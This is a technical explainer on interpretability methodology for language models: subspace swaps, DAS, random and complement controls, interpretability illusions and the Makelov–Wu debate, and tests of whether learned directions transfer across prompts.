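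In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for swaps of model components. The measured effect of one component also includes its interactions with the others. They prove that these interactions scale with the distance between the original and inserted activations, and are negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two. Shares are therefore easier to interpret when the source and target prompts are similar.

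*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests dividing a swap's effect by the gap between the two unedited runs. If the Colosseum prompt's own logit difference is −5, that gap is 9 points, of which the full-state swap covers 78% and the subspace swap 67%. Dividing by this gap measures how much of the total difference between the prompts the subspace can account for, while dividing by the full-state swap's effect measures how much of the influence at this layer and token lies in the subspace.

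### Controls

The usual control is a random subspace, but giving it the same rank as the chosen subspace isn't enough. On average, a random subspace with $k$ of $d$ dimensions contains $k/d$ of the squared length of the difference between source and target. For 4 of 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1/32 of the length. If the chosen subspace contains 60% of the length, swapping it changes the state about 19 times as much as swapping the random one, so the random swap may fail only because the change is too small.

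To match the size, let $\delta = h_{\text{source}} - h$ and let $P_r$ be the random projector. The control is then

$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert P\delta \rVert}{\lVert P_r\delta \rVert}\, P_r\delta$$

Stretching the random part makes the intervention no longer a true swap, so it is worth running the unstretched version too. A single random draw can be misleading, as experiments by Steele and colleagues showed, and the number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. If the real subspace beats all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or about 5%. Reaching 1% takes 99 draws.

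Random directions are also easy to beat, because most of them point where the model's states hardly vary and its later layers hardly respond. The other controls are harder:

| Control | How to run it | What a strong effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | Swap everything outside the subspace | The answer is also available elsewhere |
| Another fact's subspace | Build one the same way for, say, opening years | Many subspaces at this site can move the city |
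| Shuffled labels | Rebuild the subspace after scrambling which answer goes with which state | The fitting method can produce the effect by itself |
| Unrelated prompts | Use the city subspace for a swap between two questions about painters | The subspace carries more than cities |

How to shuffle depends on the method. With DAS, the researcher trains on randomly reassigned answers. If training can fit these almost as well as the correct ones, success on the training pairs is not evidence that the subspace carries the fact. With an SVD of paired differences, the researcher pairs the states at random. Reversing the pairs isn't enough, because it leaves the directions unchanged. Random pairing makes the SVD approximately equivalent to PCA on the centred states, so comparing the result with the original shows what the original pairing contributed. In the earlier four-prompt example, random pairing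 would return the format direction.

Unrelated prompts are necessary because a subspace can do well on a swap test even if it carries too much information. Fabien, in an Alignment Forum post on experiments with the older models GPT-J and GPT-2, points out that a subspace containing all the information in the state would score 100%. Fabien therefore also reports swaps on concepts that a direction should not affect. A direction fitted to American politics worked poorly on its own prompts and also disturbed predictions about gender. The gender direction did well in swaps, even on French sentences after training on English, but Fabien later reported that removing it had not consistently reduced bias on gender benchmarks.

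### A subspace for the relation being asked about

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* applies several of these controls to factual relations. The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt gives twelve examples of one relation, such as countries and their capitals, and then a new subject for the model to complete. A corrupted version shuffles the answers in the examples, which keeps the format and length but obscures the relation. The study covers 34 relations, with 90 held-out questions for each.

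The researchers took hidden states from the last token at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and stacked them in a matrix $H$. A second matrix, $Y$, held the output vector for the first token of each correct answer. They then computed the SVD of

$$C = \frac{1}{n} H^{\top} Y$$

and kept the top directions on the side of the hidden states until these accounted for 98% of the sum of squared singular values. This took 73 of 4,096 dimensions. The 98% therefore refers to how the states vary together with the answers, not to the variance of the states alone, and building the subspace requires knowing the answers. The researchers used the same procedure at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B and obtained 45 of 3,584 dimensions.

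They then inserted parts of the clean prompt's state into the run with the weaker prompt (which the study describes as corrupted in one place and as having no examples in another):

| Part inserted | Llama accuracy | Gap recovered | Qwen accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Full state | 65.5% | 98% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Subspace | 60.5% | 79% | 53.0% | 84% |
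| Complement | 40.0% | 0% | 21.0% | −47% |

The gap is the distance to the accuracy with clean prompts, which was 66.0% for Llama and 57.0% for Qwen. Inserting 1.8% of Llama's dimensions recovered about four fifths of the gap, while inserting the other 98.2% recovered none. In Qwen, inserting the complement made the model worse. Swapping a complement can evidently cause harm itself, so a result of zero could also mean that a benefit and a harm cancelled out.

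Another test varied the number of examples. The researchers computed how the state changed between a run with no examples and a run with one or more, then added only the subspace part of that change to the run with no examples. Accuracy, rather than the share of a gap, was 51% with one example and about 66% from four examples on. The full model's accuracy went from 55% to 75%. The complement did help here, with accuracy rising from 39% to 58% as the number of examples grew. The subspace is therefore the stronger carrier in this test, but not the only one.

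To compare subspaces of equal rank, the researchers gave the model a subject with one relation and inserted the state for the same subject with another relation. The prediction switched to the new relation's answer in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task. With no intervention, the rate was 2.5%. The difference is large, but the study doesn't report how much results varied across random subspaces or whether the edits were matched for size. On average, a random 73-dimensional subspace would contain only about 13% of the length of the full change.

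A noise experiment did match the size of the perturbations, using noise about twice as long as the state itself. Inside the subspace, the noise reduced accuracy to a little over 20%, while in the complement it left accuracy at roughly two thirds. But the complement has 4,023 dimensions and the subspace only 73, so each dimension of the complement received about a seventh as much noise. Noise confined to another 73-dimensional subspace would be a fairer comparison.

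The researchers claim that the subspace carries the relation, such as "capital of", not that it carries the link between France and Paris. They fitted one subspace to 34 relations at once, and their swaps changed the relation requested in the prompt while keeping the subject the same, so these tests don't isolate a single fact.

The subspace may partly carry the answer itself rather than the relation, because layer 30 is close to the end of the model and the researchers built the subspace from the answers' output vectors. Changing the subject as well as the relation would separate the two explanations. For example, the target prompt could ask for the capital of France and the source prompt for the official language of Brazil. The swap should produce "French" if the subspace carries the relation and "Portuguese" if it carries the answer.

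### Equal-sized random pushes, and a removal that does nothing

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) has a good example of a size-matched control. It studies a behaviour, the choice of output language, rather than a fact, but it takes its directions from the singular directions of hidden states. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav ran PCA on states from translated sentence pairs, kept 150 components and picked the one that best separated the two languages. Srivastav then added this direction to the states, measuring its strength in multiples of the average distance between the languages.

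At layer 18, adding five times the average distance from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese. A random vector of the same length produced 2.7%, and the unedited model produced none. Pushing toward English reduced the Chinese share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector left it at 86.6%. The effect depends on the direction of the push, not just its size. The control was less clear in the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, where random vectors also caused some switching, so each model and layer needs its own control.

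Adding five times the natural distance is a large change, and removing the direction had different results. On Chinese prompts, removing it in Qwen's early and middle layers left the Chinese share at the original 89.0%, while removing it at the last layer, 24, reduced the share to 17.6%. So in the earlier layers, a probe could read the language from a single direction that the model does not need.

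Removing a direction may be ineffective for at least two reasons. Srivastav favours the explanation that other directions carry the same information, partly because removal was even less complete for Spanish. Alternatively, a backup pathway may restore the information, for example if later layers read the Chinese words in the prompt and write the language signal again. Removing the direction at every layer from the chosen one onward would help distinguish these explanations. If the output then switches to English, later layers had probably been restoring the signal. If it stays Chinese, other directions must be carrying the language.

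Removal at the last layer made the model revert to English, which Srivastav interprets as its default. This was a mean replacement, and because each language had the same number of sentences, it put the state halfway between the languages. The result shows that the model treats this midpoint as English, but not that a state with no language information would also lead to English.

### States that no prompt produces

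A subspace swap can produce an unnatural state even when the inserted values are natural, because it combines parts of two states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If a model's states fill a disc of radius 1, then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both possible. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The paper also reports measurements in real models, where average-difference vectors, a version of DAS and reconstructions from sparse autoencoders all produced states that differed from natural ones.

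Such states are harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. They are a problem when they activate something that natural states don't. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a unit is active only when $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$ is positive. Class A has the states $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and class B has $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The sum is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit never fires. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B state gives

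$$(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$$

The sum is now 0.5, the unit fires, and this alone changes the network's decision to A. The addition was exactly as large as the natural difference between the classes, so keeping $\alpha$ at 1 doesn't rule out the problem. (The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues describe can cause a similar false success.)

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt could produce the hidden state that results from adding a vector to a model's activations. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to hidden states doesn't reach every possible vector. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many states in a continuous space. They prove that adding an average-difference vector at every token almost surely gives a state that no prompt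 can produce.

The proof treats the squared distance between the edited state and another prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. For models with smooth activation functions, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. A similar argument shows that a vector chosen to match another prompt's state at one token almost surely fails to match it at the next.

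This result is limited because it concerns only exact equality. A change in the thousandth decimal place would also make a state differ from every natural one, and nobody would expect that to affect the answer. The theorems don't establish whether an edited state can come very close to a natural one. They also don't directly cover a subspace swap at a single token. A full-state swap inserts a state that some prompt produced, but places it among tokens from a different prompt.

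The paper's experiments used three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and steering vectors for two behaviours, refusal and a persona. An algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find one that reproduced a given state. It recovered the original prompts from natural states, but with steered states it failed at the first token every time. When Mishra and colleagues instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. So steering had moved the state away from its own prompt without bringing it close to another. Successfully steering a model this way shows how the later layers handle an unusual input, which may differ from what they do when a prompt changes the answer.

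One safeguard is to discard edited states that lie too far from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags states by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. Its default threshold of 2 is reasonable for a single coordinate but too low for high-dimensional states, because a natural state's typical distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions and reaches about 64 for 4,096 of them. A threshold based on natural states that were not used to fit the measure would be safer.

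Distance from natural states may still not identify false successes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all normal test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. In a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying these false successes (AUC 0.21 to 0.46). They tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine successes, perhaps because a small push was enough to trigger a hidden pathway.

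Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in the unmodified models, using tasks on grammar, pronouns and names. They limited each later MLP unit to its normal range and measured how much of the answer's margin disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful full-state swaps, average-difference additions and ordinary DAS swaps lost more than a typical natural margin, which suggests that few of them relied on units outside their normal range. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes when the hidden pathways worked through unusual combinations of units that each stayed within range.

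## When a subspace changes the answer without carrying the fact

A swap can produce exactly the predicted answer along a direction that the model doesn't normally use to carry it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It arises when a direction mixes two unrelated ingredients:

- a causally disconnected direction, along which the source and target states differ but which nothing later in the model reads
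- a dormant direction, along which the two states hardly differ but which would change the output if something pushed it.

Swapping either one alone does nothing, because the disconnected direction has no route to the output and the dormant one has no difference to transfer. Swapping along their sum can change the answer. Let $p$ be the disconnected unit vector, $q$ the dormant one, and $g$ the gap between source and target along $p$. The direction $v = (p + q)/\sqrt{2}$ then picks up a difference of $g/\sqrt{2}$, and the swap adds

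$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{g}{2}\,(p + q)$$

Only the push along $q$ has an effect. With a different mix, $v = p\cos\alpha + q\sin\alpha$, the push along $q$ is $g\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$. This is largest at 45 degrees, so training for the strongest effect favours equal parts of $p$ and $q$.

### A network with an idle unit

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes a number $x$ and returns it:

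$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The unit $h_1$ copies the input, but the output does not depend on $h_1$. The unit $h_2$ is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The unit $h_3$ passes the input to the output. The table shows swaps from a run with $x = 3$ into a run with $x = 1$.

| Swapped part | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
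| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Everything except $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, −1, 3) | 1 |
| The plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

In the third row, the difference between the two states is $(2, 0, 2)$ and its projection onto the direction is $(1, 1, 0)$. The new state is $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$. The swap succeeds even though $h_3$ keeps the target's value, because the swap sets $h_2$ to a value that no input produces.

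Swapping the whole plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$ exposes the problem. The plane contains the illusory direction, yet swapping all of it leaves the output at 1, because $h_2$ goes back to its natural value of 0. Comparing the swap with its complement misses the problem, because the illusory direction accounts for 100% of the full-state effect and its complement for 0%, exactly as $h_3$ and its complement do.

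An SVD of the hidden states gives $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ as the only direction with a nonzero singular value. Swapping along it reproduces the natural state for $x = 3$, so the swap can't have activated a dormant unit. But $h_1$ and $h_3$ always change together in this network, and the swap changes both, so its success doesn't show which of them changed the answer.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. In earlier work on this task, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP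 in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

That MLP should therefore be a poor place to find the signal. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to learn one direction in its 3,072 hidden units, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, which should make the model prefer the repeated name. If $D$ is the logit difference (correct name minus repeated name) before the swap and $D'$ is the difference after it, the measure is

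$$1 - \frac{D'}{D}$$

At 0% the swap has no effect, at 100% it removes the preference for the correct name, and above 100% it reverses the preference.

| Swapped part | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that can reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
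| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP affects the rest of the model only through a matrix that maps its 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected from the output. The learned direction had a length of about 0.65 in the disconnected space and 0.75 outside it, close to the predicted equal split. Its disconnected part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the part that could reach the output. Removing the disconnected part reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name.

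Overfitting to particular names is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects and places, and a new template. The effect also occurs with more than one direction. Swapping a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%. Splitting each of its directions into a disconnected part and the rest gave a 200-dimensional subspace that contained the original, but swapping this larger subspace reduced the difference by only 17%. This larger swap corresponds to swapping the plane in the small network.

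Makelov and colleagues then computed the MLP's output with random weights, scaled to give outputs of a realistic size, and trained a new direction in its hidden units. When they swapped activations along this direction, they added only the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. The new direction reduced the logit difference more than the original one did, although the random MLP had learned nothing about names. This is probably because the MLP's input already contains the name order, so its hidden units reflect it. The MLP's output matrix can also write in essentially any direction of the residual stream, including the one the later heads read. An MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it will therefore often contain an illusory direction, whatever the MLP normally does.

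The residual-stream direction passed several further tests. Its cosine similarity with the direction the name-copying heads were most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the part that those heads could read, the reduction was still 127.5%. The earlier heads that carry the name-order signal also write to this direction during normal runs, which supports the interpretation that the model uses it to carry that signal.

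At the last token, the residual stream after layer 8 contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so no earlier component can bypass the swap there. Information can bypass an MLP's hidden units through the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS to the residual stream. This is a weaker safeguard at a fact's subject token, because later tokens may already have received information from it at earlier layers.

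### Swapping individual facts

The factual-recall experiment used GPT2-XL and CounterFact. Makelov and colleagues took the dataset's first 1,000 examples, kept the facts that the model recalled correctly, and sampled 5 pairs of facts from each relation with at least 5 facts. This gave 40 pairs across 8 relations. The facts in each pair shared a relation but had different answers, as with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

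They patched one direction of an MLP's hidden activation from the last token of one subject into the last token of the other. They used DAS to train a separate direction for each pair, maximising the source answer's logit minus the target answer's. They repeated this for MLPs at different layers.

The learned directions very often changed the answer, for example from Paris to Rome. Keeping only the part that could reach the output removed this effect, and replacing the MLP's entire hidden activation hardly changed the difference between the two answers' logits. The disconnected part of each direction closely resembled the difference between the two subjects' activations. The direction therefore seems to obtain the difference between the subjects from components that the output ignores, then use it to push the output toward "Rome". (The same geometry can make an edit to the MLP's weights succeed.)

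Finding such a direction is therefore not good evidence that the MLP normally supplies the fact. MLPs may still contribute to recall, however. Hochman and colleagues found that several layers usually retrieve a fact together, so replacing one MLP may have little effect even when it contributes.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include all five developers of DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the geometry but object to the word "illusion". They argue mainly that the test for an illusion can reject a good explanation.

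Their example is $h_3$ in the small network, which both groups regard as an intuitive carrier of the input. The output depends on the vector $w = (0, 2, 1)$. Projecting the direction of $h_3$ onto $w$ gives $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. The remaining part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. In a swap from $x = 3$ into $x = 1$, the projected vector alone raises the output from 1 to 1.4, while all of $h_3$ raises it to 3. $h_3$ therefore loses 80% of its effect when the disconnected part is removed. The supposedly illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, loses only 60% by the same calculation, so the test makes $h_3$ look worse.

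However, the calculation uses a projected vector shorter than 1, while a swap along a one-dimensional subspace uses a unit vector. Rescaled to unit length, the projections of both directions become the same vector and produce the full effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that rescaling would make the loss for $h_3$ even larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network either way. The GPT-2 result is different because the part of that model that can reach the output spans 768 dimensions and can be nearly dormant.

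Wu and colleagues also point out that when a model's input changes, its hidden state usually changes in some directions that later components ignore, so a direction that captures the natural change can have a large disconnected part. This is a good reason not to call a direction illusory just because it has a disconnected part. In the name task, the stronger evidence of an illusion is that the swap's effect mostly disappeared both when the disconnected part was removed and when the whole MLP was swapped.

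Wu and colleagues object to the experiments' choice of metric and training data. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the predictions in the name task, which they would have interpreted as a failure to find the signal. They point out that a swap could reduce the logit difference by about 50% while making only a trivial change to a name's probability, from 0.505 to 0.5025. Percentages can mislead in this way, but GPT-2 Small starts this task at odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing a logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is substantial for one direction in one component. Makelov and colleagues add that several components of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, and that three such contributions could reliably flip the answer.

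The objection to the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that this training can succeed with any direction that returns the source prompt's answer, so the direction may not work for other facts. They think DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on different ones. The experiment still shows that a successful swap for one fact can be misleading, but it doesn't show how often a direction trained and tested that way would mislead in factual recall.

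Wu and colleagues repeated the name task and largely agreed on the results. Their learned direction flipped about 70% of the predictions in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. At that layer, the success rate was about 11% in the block's input, 48% in its attention output and 69% in the block's output. They concluded that the MLPs carry hardly any information about name order.

Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues that directions like the one in the MLP will be common, and that researchers should study how natural changes relate to the directions that later components read. They also support using metrics other than the share of flipped answers. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the "true" explanation, and that the distinction between disconnected, dormant and faithful directions in their small network is artificial. Rotating the network's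 hidden units gives a network that behaves the same way, but in which the supposedly illusory direction carries the input. Makelov and colleagues also can't rule out that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the name order and normally cancel each other out, although they consider it unlikely.

The dispute is therefore partly about what a swap is meant to show. The illusory direction is a real discovery if a researcher claims only that it can control the answer. But a successful swap along one of a component's directions isn't enough to show that the component carries the fact during normal runs. Makelov and colleagues have the better argument on this second claim, because the random MLP shows that a swap can succeed even when the component has learned nothing relevant.

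### How a part can exceed the whole

Both learned directions in the GPT-2 table had a larger effect than the whole state they came from. The MLP direction scored 46.7% against −8%, and the residual-stream direction scored 140.7% against 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this excess can come from the training objective, so it isn't enough to conclude that a learned direction isolates the relevant information better.

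Let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the state, and let $\delta$ be the difference between source and target. As in the earlier sum over singular directions, a swap along a unit vector $d$ changes the output by $e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \delta)$ if the later layers are roughly linear. Adding this over a complete set of orthogonal directions gives $w \cdot \delta$, the effect of the full-state swap. One direction can therefore exceed the full effect only if the remaining directions together push the answer back. The largest possible effect of one direction is

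$$e_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \delta + \|w\|\,\|\delta\|\right)$$

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between $w$ and $\delta$.

In the small network, $w = (0, 2, 1)$ and $\delta = (2, 0, 2)$, so swapping the full state raises the output by 2, while swapping only along the best single direction raises it by 4.16. The single-direction swap turns the target's state into about $(2, 1.26, 2.63)$ and gives an output of 5.16, although neither original run produces an output above 3. Swapping the rest of the state would lower the output by 2.16. This direction doesn't isolate the input more cleanly than $h_3$ does, and its extra effect comes from raising the dormant unit.

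When $w$ and $\delta$ are orthogonal, the full-state swap has no effect but the direction halfway between them still does. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, so it is an extreme case of a more general effect. Swapping along $\delta$ itself gives exactly the full effect, as does swapping along $w$. Only a mixture of the two can exceed it, and if $\theta$ is the angle between them, the maximum as a multiple of the full effect is

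$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

For a set of prompt pairs, the average effect of a direction $d$ is $d^{\top}Md$, where $M$ is the symmetric part of the average of $w\delta^{\top}$. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ predicts the largest average effect of any single direction. A researcher can compute this eigenvalue before training.

### What the training objective rewards

The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has changed the output more than the source prompt would. Training with this loss therefore favours directions with inflated effects. A squared-error loss is instead lowest when the swap's effect matches a chosen target, such as the effect of replacing the entire input.

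Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this difference matters, using 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained one direction in the last token's state after the final layer, where swapping the full state gives exactly the same output as the source prompt. Both versions started from the same random directions, so only the loss differed between runs.

The search found a direction that could exceed the full effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS with the usual loss exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full effect, depending on the model. When the loss was instead a squared error aimed at the full effect, the result was typically 3.0% away from it. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change and the output direction was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a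 maximum of about 3.3 times the full effect.

Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem, because training can produce an inflated shift that works for all of them. The evidence closest to factual recall comes from RAVEL, a benchmark that includes questions such as which language people speak in a given city. On its test prompts, DAS exceeded the full effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. Separate training and test examples, which Wu and colleagues rightly recommend, can't show whether the size of the effect comes from the model or the training objective.

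Tanyel and Ayvaz also mapped the effects at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models, which have up to a billion parameters each. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the full-state swap in 16,489 of them. In 4,300, the full-state swap had no significant positive effect, even when combined with another region of the sentence, but DAS still changed the output. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

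Changes in attention explain much of the excess effect of learned directions over full-state swaps. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified a movie review as positive or negative. Swapping the full state at the review's verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while swapping one learned direction there produced 86%. The learned direction, unlike the full-state swap, made the last token attend more strongly to the verb. Holding attention weights at their original values removed nearly all of the excess. Across all the mapped sites, it removed 58% of the learned directions' combined excess but kept 90% of the full-state swaps' combined effect.

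In the negation study by Yoon and colleagues, the learned category subspace in Llama 3.1-8B had more than twice the effect of the full state. The training objective may explain some of that difference. The subspace could still be meaningful, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the full-state swap, and it had strong independent support.

### Checking a learned effect

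For a direction at one layer and one part of the sentence, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a procedure that they call the route test:

1. Measure the effect of swapping along the direction.
2. Measure the full-state swap at the same site. Also swap the site together with each other region of that layer, and calculate how much the site adds. Use the training pairs to decide which comparison has the larger effect, then measure it on the test pairs.
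3. Repeat the directional swap with all later attention weights fixed at their values in the unmodified target run.
4. Calculate confidence intervals for the effects and for the difference between them.

If the full-state effect is clearly positive, the researcher reports the directional effect as a multiple of it. If the full-state effect isn't clearly positive, but the directional effect is and is also larger, the site is "off-route", meaning that the direction changes the output there even though the model's full state shows no significant effect of its own. Otherwise, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the site.

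The learned MLP direction in GPT-2 looks suspicious by this standard, because swapping the complete MLP had a slightly negative effect while swapping along the learned direction had a large positive one. But the illusory direction in the small network would pass if the researcher compared it only with the complete hidden state, since both swaps raise the output by 2. The test therefore identifies inflated effects but can miss directions that work through a dormant unit.

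The linear theory also doesn't always hold inside a real network. At 4,894 of the mapped sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the maximum the theory predicted, mostly by changing attention. The route test measures the effects directly, so it doesn't rely on the linear approximation.

### Finding every mechanism one looks for

A high score is also weak evidence for a hypothesis if training produces similar scores for competing hypotheses. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* uses prompts that introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then require a pronoun for the technician. A model could retrieve the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent pronoun, or use the stereotypical "he".

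The researchers trained a version of DAS for each of the three mechanisms at every second layer of six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They found a subspace for every mechanism in every model, with success rates from 0.60 to 1.00 at the best layers. These scores alone don't show that the mechanisms are separate, because two mechanisms can predict the same pronoun.

To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers built three sets of 14,400 examples. In each set, two mechanisms predicted the same pronoun for the source prompt and the third predicted a different one. Qwen2.5-7B still had success rates of 0.82 to 1.00 for all three mechanisms in every set. In one set, for example, the technician's own pronoun and the most recent pronoun might both be "she", while the stereotypical pronoun was "he". The subspace trained for the technician's own pronoun had a success rate of 0.92, and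 the one trained for the stereotype had a rate of 0.95. Training could evidently find a successful subspace for either answer, although in different layers.

Testing the frozen subspaces on all three sets was more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for the most recent pronoun scored 0.90 on the set designed to isolate it, while the other two scored 0.32 and 0.39. On another set, it scored 0.53 and the others scored 0.94 and 0.81. The paper concludes that recency has a distinct subspace, but that the subspaces for the technician's own pronoun and the stereotype largely overlap.

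The paper also has evidence from outside DAS for its broader claim that all three mechanisms operate together. The researchers swapped full states without training a subspace, then combined the resulting predictions for the three mechanisms. The combined model accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the language models' behaviour. The inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe can't directly explain that result. A high-scoring DAS subspace for each mechanism would have been weak evidence on its own.

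### Directions computed without training on the answer

An SVD of centred hidden states avoids the simplest form of the illusion. Every singular direction with a nonzero singular value is a linear combination of the centred states, so if the states never vary along a dormant direction, these singular directions have no component along it. The SVD also isn't optimised to change the answer.

It can still combine a feature that the later layers use with one they don't, as it did with $h_1$ and $h_3$. In a factual question, it might combine "Paris" with "France". More data of the same kind won't separate them, so the researcher still needs pairs like the earlier one, with landmarks in Paris and Lyon.

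Inflated effects can also arise by accident. In the earlier four-prompt example, the direction tilted 10 degrees from the answer axis overshot the full-state swap by about 10 points because it turned part of the difference in format into a push toward Paris. A singular direction that mixes format and answer could do the same, even though nobody trained it to change the output.

An SVD of gradients can pick out a dormant direction. In the small network, every gradient is $(0, 2, 1)$, so the top singular direction points mostly toward the dormant unit. Swapping along it from $x = 3$ into $x = 1$ gives the state $(1, 0.8, 1.4)$ and the correct output of 3. The dormant unit accounts for 1.6 of the increase of 2. The full-state swap has the same effect, so checking whether the subspace swap has a larger effect than the full swap wouldn't reveal the problem.

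Selecting directions by their effect can reintroduce the training problem. Suppose four singular directions contribute +5, +3, −2 and −2 to the logit difference, so the full-state swap changes it by +4. A researcher who keeps the two directions with the largest effects will report +8, twice the full effect, without having trained anything. Choosing the layer, rank or scaling to maximize the effect creates the same bias. It is safer to keep the directions in their original order and aim to match the full-state effect rather than find the largest one.

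## Testing whether the subspace works in other prompts

A swap can reach the answer by the model's normal route and still work only with the wording used to compute the subspace. A transfer test checks for this by changing only the prompt and keeping every frozen setting. If the subspace came from prompts such as "The Colosseum is in", the researcher tries it on less and less similar prompts.

### Five kinds of new prompt

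In the table, the source is the Eiffel Tower and the target is the Colosseum. A subspace that carries the city should therefore change the answer from Rome to Paris in every prompt whose answer is a city.

| What changes | Target prompt | Success | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The Colosseum is located in" | "Paris" replaces "Rome" | The effect depends on particular words |
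| Template | "Question: Where is the Colosseum? Answer:" | "Paris" replaces "Rome" | The effect depends on the type of prompt |
| Answer format | The same question with the options A (Rome), B (Paris) and C (Milan) | "B", or whichever letter stands for Paris | The subspace carries a word or a letter, not the city |
| Relation | "The Colosseum opened in the year" | The year stays the same | The subspace carries the landmark's identity, or the swap disturbs recall in general |
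| Language | "Il Colosseo si trova a" | "Parigi" replaces "Roma" | The subspace carries the English word, or Italian prompts use other directions |

The order is approximate. A subspace could fail with lettered options and still work in Italian, so it's worth running all five tests even after a failure. The Italian prompt is especially useful because its answer is a different word. A subspace that promotes the English word would raise "Paris" there, while one that carries the city would raise "Parigi".

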